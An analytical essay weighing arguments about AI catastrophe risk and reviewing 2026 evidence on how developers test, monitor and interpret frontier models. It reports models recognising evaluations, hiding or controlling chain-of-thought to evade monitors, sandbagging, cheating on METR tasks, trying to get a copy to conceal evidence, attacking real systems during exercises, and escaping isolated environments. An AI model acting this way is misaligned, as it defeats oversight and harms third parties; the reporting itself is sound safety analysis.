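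The argument so far does not show that an unintended goal would be lethal. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2006 against assuming that an AI able to wipe out humanity would do so. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, because a superintelligence could also bake a city-sized cheesecake but would do so only if it had that goal. To fill this gap, he and Soares argue that people use land, energy and matter that would be useful for almost any other goal, so a system that pursued such a goal with overwhelming ability would leave no room for people. Someone could accept all their claims about training and testing and still doubt this step. Models learn from human writing, for example, and might pick up concerns close enough to human ones.

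If every step of the argument holds, the outcome doesn't depend on who builds the system or how careful they mean to be. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They give today's researchers almost no chance of success.

The danger could be very large even if they are overconfident. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five steps to catastrophe: the system learns an unintended goal, its makers can't see this, their tests miss it, the failure is irreversible, and the goal is lethal. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

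### A developer that can wait

The calculation assumes that somebody builds the system. Suppose instead that there is only one developer, with no deadline, and it knows that it doesn't understand what it is making. It can study weaker systems and put off building the dangerous one for as long as it likes. Its ignorance can do harm only if it has some reason to build the dangerous system, and people who think the race is the main danger would say that the reason is competition.

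Yudkowsky concedes part of this. In 2006 he wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI (one with the benevolent motives its makers intended) is not deadly in itself if you know that you don't know how.

His colleagues' ratings also support this view. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) used their own judgement to rate the dangers of four possible futures. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high if governments continue to regulate lightly or if the United States gathers development into one national project. They rated it as intermediate if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They rated it as low only under an international halt, which would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could safely resume, perhaps after decades.

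Barnett and Scher rate the national project no better than competing companies, even though it would have central control over safeguards. But the project in their scenario is still racing other countries, so its rating doesn't show how much removing competition would help. The halt is better evidence, because it would begin with researchers who understood AI no better than they would under the other plans, and Barnett and Scher still consider the risk low. Their ratings imply that limited understanding is dangerous only if someone decides to build advanced AI.

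However, a developer that waits may not remain the only one able to build an AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that better hardware reduces the understanding needed to build one. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error and no understanding. He saw no obvious reason why better hardware would also make an AI friendlier. People who know less than the cautious developer could therefore become able to build what it held back, and they might do so without wanting to beat anyone.

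### Ignorance that nobody notices

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people may not realize they don't understand AI. He opens his chapter by writing that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In a companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he observes that even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world in which to pursue their aims. Hardly anyone would press a button that they knew would destroy the world, but someone might press it believing that it did something else, and that person would have no reason to wait.

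Yudkowsky thinks this mistake is unusually easy to make about AI. A civil engineer can explain why a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles, but an alchemist who expected a recipe to turn lead into gold could not have explained why it shouldn't turn gold into lead. People also predict what a mind will do by imagining themselves in its place, which always gives them an answer, right or wrong. He cites a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The participants still tended to imagine it with human limits, though less so than people who heard the same stories about God.

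Yudkowsky also uses himself as an example. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that it took him until late 2002 to realise what AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would really have done. The designs were only proposals, so this is evidence about how long such a mistake can last, but not about how often it would lead to disaster.

Unlike the alchemists, many frontier developers in 2026 admit that they do not fully understand their models. But a team that agrees nobody understands large models may still be overconfident about its own, believing it is safe because it has passed a particular set of tests. Critch and Krueger's "unrecognised misalignment" is a failure of this kind.

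Having several developers makes such a mistake more likely, even if they are not racing. The developer most confident that its system is safe will deploy first. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a lethal system was safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them made that mistake.

This reply answers the objection only if the developer would still make the mistake with more time. A developer with no rivals can invite critics, repeat its tests and investigate small surprises, and each of these may reveal gaps in its understanding that it hadn't noticed. But if a dangerous system behaves well in every test anyone can think of, more years of testing will only make the developer more confident that the system is safe.

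### Reasons to hurry that need no rival

A developer might also see the risk correctly and go ahead anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, and his models contain no rivals. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure ageing. He thinks building one is more like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made.

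In his first model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If everyone faced only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, that would become about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, so it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the prize is so large. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

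Waiting gives researchers time to reduce *x*, but people go on dying in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), these assumptions imply that it is worth waiting while the risk is falling each year by more than

*m*₀(1 − *x*) − *m*₁

When the risk is 50%, another year has to reduce it by about 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. When the risk is 10%, it has to be about 2.2 points, because a launch is then more likely to succeed and each year of delay costs more. For a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk:

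| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delay comes at a middling rate of progress. When research goes quickly, the developer soon has little left to wait for, and when it goes slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths. In the second row, a sole developer that knew the risk exactly would launch with a 44% chance of killing everyone, because its researchers learn too slowly for further waiting to seem worthwhile. A low safety yield therefore leaves the developer knowing less and also makes it willing to accept more risk.

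Few people would decide this way. Most would give less weight to years in the distant future, and would refuse to gamble the years they have for a chance of many more. Bostrom shows that both attitudes generally favour a longer wait when life after the launch is longer but no better. The model also counts only people who are already alive, which is a bigger omission. He leaves future generations to later work, but notes that for their sake even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely. In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider other important factors.

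In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's models, older people have more to gain from an early launch than younger ones, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom's values could matter for the sole-developer test even if they are wrong, because whoever controls the system might act on them. An ageing ruler or a sick executive would have a personal reason to hurry. Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence as motives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, presumably because a safer system tempts such people to launch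 sooner.

These motives weaken the claim that only a race could make developers go ahead, but they don't show how strongly developers would be driven without one. In Bostrom's models, a lone developer often waits for several years, while developers in some of the race models would not dare to wait at all. He also favours moving quickly until a system is ready to launch and then holding it back for months or a few years, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system.

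He adds tests to this model by assuming that a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would then pass five independent tests only about three times in 10,000. One with a 20% risk would pass all five about a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk about 59% of the time. Such tests catch extremely dangerous systems but are poor at separating fairly dangerous ones from safer ones. They work only because dangerous systems are more likely to fail them. The tank network passed its first 100 tests because those tests all shared one flaw, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could also pass every test.

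### Learning without a full theory

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and masons built bridges long before engineers could calculate the stresses in them. People learned to use both safely from trials and accidents. Similar experience might be enough to make AI safe to use, even if no one could explain how a model produces its behaviour.

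Yudkowsky demands less theory than this objection suggests. He points out that an engineer doesn't have to predict how every possible structure would behave, or even the exact weight at which one bridge would fall. The engineer only has to choose a design that can be shown to carry at least 30 tons, and leave a safety margin. However, Yudkowsky thinks that showing even this rigorously may take much of the same understanding as calculating the exact weight. The dispute is over whether experience with AI systems could justify a similar claim without the theory.

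Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a reason to think that limited understanding could cause catastrophe without a race. They expect AI to be important, perhaps as transformative as electricity or the internet, but they reject the view that it is a separate species that may become superintelligent. In slides about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method such as the language model, turning it into a product such as an AI code editor, and diffusion, as people adopt the product and adapt to it. There is a large gap between models and useful products, and a model's high scores do not show that a product built on it will be useful.

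AI diffusion is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields it trails technical capability by decades, because institutions, organisations and regulators all limit its speed. If so, a system would make its mistakes in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a power grid, and people could correct it or refuse to give it more important work. In a later piece, "AGI is not a milestone", they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Without such a threshold, there might be no single launch that developers had to get right the first time.

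Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's impacts will be gradual and that people can control it without a technical breakthrough. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens thinks the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but she rejects the step from gradual impacts to control. Impacts may be gradual only at first, and a slow spread through the economy does not show that anyone knows how to control AI.

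The limits on diffusion also apply mainly to customers. A hospital can insist on years of evidence before it buys a system, but the developer can use the same system for its own programming and research as soon as training ends. A system that was able to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage its successor's training could do so before any hospital adopted it. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could answer that a system in a developer's data centre still has little power over the outside world, and that people would notice if it tried to get more. That answer is strong for systems about as capable as people but weaker for a superintelligence, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about future AI.

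Some people who expect superintelligence also think that developers can learn to control it. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that developers will have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can deliberately produce deceptive or reward-seeking behaviour in a weak model and see which methods detect or remove it. Bostrom's hope for rapid progress once the real system exists depends on the same kind of work.

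The usual reply is that a correction may remove the sign of a problem without removing its cause. If developers train a model until it no longer lies in their tests, it may have become honest, or it may have learned which lies they catch. A capable model might change its behaviour to pass a test, which a medicine or a bridge cannot do, so a clean test record is weaker evidence for a model unless developers can also tell why it passed.

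Even Yudkowsky did not think in 2006 that the problem was impossible to solve. He called it disrespectful to human ingenuity to declare a challenge impossible without looking closely, since a single working design would disprove the claim. He wrote that fallible people could build a friendly AI, but only once intelligence was no longer a mystery to them. He doubted that money would quickly produce that understanding. If a foundation offered 100 million dollars, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant and to produce mostly false solutions. His opponents disagree with him more about whether work on today's models leads to a solution than about whether one exists.

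### What each side would have to show

Years of good behaviour from AI systems would not settle this disagreement, because both sides expect it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch and correct most faults, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to behave well for as long as it is too weak to do otherwise.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that lessons from weak systems stop applying as systems grow stronger. Evidence for this would be models that passed every test their developers thought sufficient, then did something dangerous when they became more capable or got more access. Stronger evidence would be the same thing happening again after developers believed they had fixed the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares also need reasons to think that an unintended goal would be lethal and that nobody could contain the system in time. Evidence from present models bears on these claims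 only indirectly.

Their opponents would have to show that warnings come early enough and that people can understand them. Developers could provide good evidence by correctly predicting, several times in a row and from weaker models alone, how the next, more capable model will fail. They wouldn't need a theory of intelligence, but they would need to make the predictions before seeing the results and include situations where the model has something to gain by misbehaving.

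Someone could accept Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the technology and still think that only the race makes it deadly. They would have to show that a developer without rivals would wait, even if its leader was old, its tests all looked good, and millions of people were dying each year of diseases the system might cure.

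## What developers can and cannot tell about their own models

The dispute in the last section depends partly on how much developers can find out about a model before it does harm. They have three main sources of evidence: what the model does in tests, the reasoning it writes out, and the computations inside it. Much of what the public knows about all three comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which report on their own GPT and Claude models. Outside organisations also test some of these models.

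### Tests of behaviour

Anthropic's broadest behavioural test is an automated audit of roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. The audit measures, for example, how often a model misleads users or cooperates with misuse, so developers can compare one model with the next. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that this model, released in September, had the best audit scores so far.

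Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. Such simulations show that a model can behave in these ways, but not how often it would in real use.

Tests can miss a fault if nobody thinks to test the situation that reveals it. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic later concluded that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, though its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, had described milder forms of the same recklessness.

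Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. It has since built several such tests, including one inspired by the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. It is therefore unclear how well the 30% figure predicts their behavior in a real setting.

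### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied evaluation awareness with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models to apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one of the models, o3.

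Some of this improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. When the researchers manipulated this recognition, the model took fewer covert actions if it thought it was being tested than if it did not. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Training can therefore make test results less informative even if it makes a model behave better.

Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common when researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

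The most recent figures on evaluation awareness are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the world's most powerful model in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

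Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which cheema thinks readers need to know to judge the audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, but never in the 43% where it acts on its awareness. It would then misbehave in about 1.75% of the other runs, which is only somewhat worse than the audit suggests. But if the model recognises exactly the tests where it has most to gain by misbehaving, the other 57% provide almost no evidence of how it would act when it has that much to gain.

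### A measurement that depends on how cheating is counted

Tests of ability also have problems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete half the time.

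In June 2026, METR (2026) ran these tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks did not allow. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
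| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating also removes all the data for several of the long tasks most useful for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

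METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported other misconduct, so METR thought the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

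OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Reading the chain of thought

If a model behaves well in tests, its chain of thought may help show whether it is hiding something. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads this written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan and may catch the plan before the model carries it out. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported. Monitoring works only if models do the important reasoning in words and do not choose those words to mislead.

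In an earlier study, CoT-Control, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra. Forkast gives Astra a score of 60.9% for controllability, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast describes this as an improvement, but it is bad for monitoring, because a model that can control its written reasoning can also leave things out of it.

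OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

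But Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned. This is the likelier explanation, because most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests where someone told the model to evade. However, a model that hid more would also receive fewer flags. If the monitors rely on the same reasoning that has become less revealing, the flags alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

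Some of Astra's reasoning may never appear as text, because OpenAI used a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. The Astra system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. It is unclear how much of this decrease comes from the looped design. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. If he is right, competition could lead developers to give up a way of understanding their models that they already have.

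Even a readable chain of thought may not give the real reason for an action. Anthropic first reported that Claude had attacked real systems in the 2026 incidents because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. The company later decided that the model's own account did not justify such a strong claim.

To check the account that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere belief in the simulation had driven the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

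The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its stated reasoning was a better guide to its behaviour.

False reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one because it accepted the model's account of its situation. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour in its tests.

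### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers can check a model's account of itself against its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept or a plan, then test each interpretation by changing the pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. If it does, the pattern affects the behaviour rather than just accompanying it.

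In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues used a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses this idea to connect activity in the network's middle layers with words the model could produce. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

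The patterns in the J-space are weaker than many others in the network, but the model uses them for deliberate reasoning. For example, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

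Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison comes from a neuroscience theory that Stanislas Dehaene helped develop. While the study was in progress, he and a colleague asked Anthropic questions that led to changes in it (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). People outside the company can also try the method, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The study does not show whether Claude has experiences.

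The lens might improve safety by letting developers see what a model is considering even when it writes something else. But the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, so a bias or habit outside it could affect the model's behaviour without appearing in the lens.

Anthropic already uses interpretability to assess models before release, as in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless actions while internally aware that they were transgressive, and that it did not always mention when it recognised a test. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed that unspoken recognition.

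The tools were less helpful with the 2026 incidents. When Anthropic used them to examine whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, the results "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic learned more from the experiments with edited evidence.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to a brain scan, and thought researchers were racing against the models' growing intelligence.

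Anthropic has made progress with interpretability tools, which it now uses to review audit transcripts for signs that a model has recognized a test and is acting on that recognition. This suggests that the tools have become part of its routine work. However, its assessment of Mythos 5 also included interpretability and still did not reveal how severe the model's recklessness could be, so it is doubtful that the tools can already detect most problems reliably.

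It would also be hard to tell when Anthropic had met the goal. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can calculate what share the tools detect. Amodei's essay describes one way around this, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. Researchers can then count how often the teams succeed, but planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

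### AI systems that do alignment research

Some of the most encouraging results come from using AI systems as researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to find training methods to correct ten alignment failures in other models. The failures included deception, flattering users, and giving in to attempts to get around safety rules. Claude proposed methods, ran experiments, and used the results to improve its next attempt.

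It found methods that improved the target scores for all ten failures without reducing the models' capabilities. For deception, the best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started out honest in 60% of cases, for example, closing 85% of the gap would raise this to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%.

Claude might have found ways to raise the scores without making the models safer. To check, the researchers tested the methods on benchmarks that Claude had not used, and with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with difficult users. They also tested them on models more than four times larger. The methods still worked, so Claude had not merely fitted them to one set of questions or one size of model.

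An earlier Anthropic project studied how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which is closer to the problem that superintelligence would pose. Anthropic found that its automated researchers did better than human researchers on this problem too. If such results carry over to frontier models, the output of safety research could rise quickly, because a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher at once.

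But both projects had a score that the agents could improve. Searching for a fault that nobody has noticed is harder to automate, because it has no score yet. A method can also correct a known failure without anyone learning what caused it. For instance, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for it.

### Why Anthropic rates the risk as "low"

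Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still used the words "very low" in July 2026. The company raised the rating to "low" after it disclosed the cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty.

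Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about has low expected harm. Anthropic reports that it has seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but thinks these are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

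Anthropic also considers it very unlikely that a model could be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing. If the misalignment appeared only in certain circumstances, the company expects that its safeguards, including monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of model-written code, would probably prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims concern people who might deliberately make a model misaligned, safeguards against misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and whether the company has considered the right threats.

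Anthropic bases its case against severe hidden misalignment on its experience with earlier models, training processes it designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained its current models, and its tests of those models. It describes two of these as making hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Together the four are stronger evidence, as long as they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that was very good at hiding its misalignment could undermine several of them at once, so the case depends heavily on the claim that models have only weak covert capabilities.

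Some evidence counts against that claim. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The *Risk Report* also acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes, and that covert capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

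The rating also depends on what the models cannot yet do. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its researchers, and has not seen AI double the company's pace of development for a sustained period. METR similarly thinks that, for current models, limited capability does more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. A more capable model with the same faults might therefore deserve a worse rating. Anthropic may also find it harder to tell when models become able to automate research, because its most concrete tests of this have begun to "saturate", meaning that the scores no longer capture further gains in ability.

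### Whether understanding is keeping up

Researchers clearly understand more about how models work than they did when Amodei wrote his essay. It is harder to tell whether their understanding is improving as fast as the models, because every available measure has a flaw.

A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often, because it can do more harm on the rare occasions when it does. If harmful actions become half as common but three times as damaging, the expected harm rises by 50%. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's description of that model as its best aligned to date but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

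The number of faults researchers find is a poor measure of how well developers understand their models, because it rises when researchers search harder as well as when models get worse. Comparing understanding with capability would also require a reliable measure of capability, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treats cheating by the model.

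A better measure would be whether developers can forecast how each new model will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's opponents would have to show that developers can do this anyway. The forecasts would have to cover real use, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

Developers' understanding of their most capable models is probably falling behind, judging by the evidence from 2026. Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, and Mythos 5.2 acts on its recognition of tests more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic also says that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance. The best reason to expect a change is that automated researchers should improve along with the models they study, but so far they have mainly shown that they can fix faults people have already found.

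## What competition has done to safety decisions, and what caused the 2026 incidents

The race models showed why competitors might cut safety to get ahead, but not whether real developers do so. Since 2025, developers have added provisions about rivals to their safety rules, but they have also accepted some disadvantage by stopping work while those rivals continued. In 2026, their AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, so we can now ask whether haste or ignorance caused the damage in particular cases.

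### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards that models at each level would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

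Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI identifies the main justification as a collective action problem. The risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and all would gain if all held back, but Anthropic expected to fall behind if it slowed down alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that after a lone pause "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

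Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a safety rule depend directly on the company's position in the race. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

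Anthropic added duties at the same time, including a roadmap for its safety work, regular risk reports and external review, which it described as gains in transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). A published report may shame a company into stopping, but it is a weaker safeguard than a promise to stop.

Anthropic's argument assumes that its rivals would not slow down if it did, and that it is more careful than whoever would overtake it. The first assumption is doubtful under the Chicago model of competing companies, in which a company that can convincingly commit to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge after 29 months, so rivals have less reason to believe the next one. The second assumption may be true, but every developer can believe the same about itself, and if they all do, they can all use the argument to justify continuing.

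OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the threshold is well below a catastrophe.

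Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew immediate criticism. To see why, suppose that three developers have safeguards that stop 90%, 80% and 50% of attempts at misuse. If the two more careful companies both follow OpenAI's clause, each may weaken its safeguards to as low as 50%, so the least careful developer sets the minimum for all three. The clause is still narrower than Anthropic's new rule, because a rival triggers it only by releasing a dangerous system, not just by being ahead.

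In mid-2026 OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to revise its rules, so the adjustment clause may not last in its current form. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see whether it ever uses the clause.

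### Pauses while rivals carried on

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. It then paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra the following week.

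In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to leave isolated environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes. It also reported that no easy route to the internet had let agents hide their actions from its monitors.

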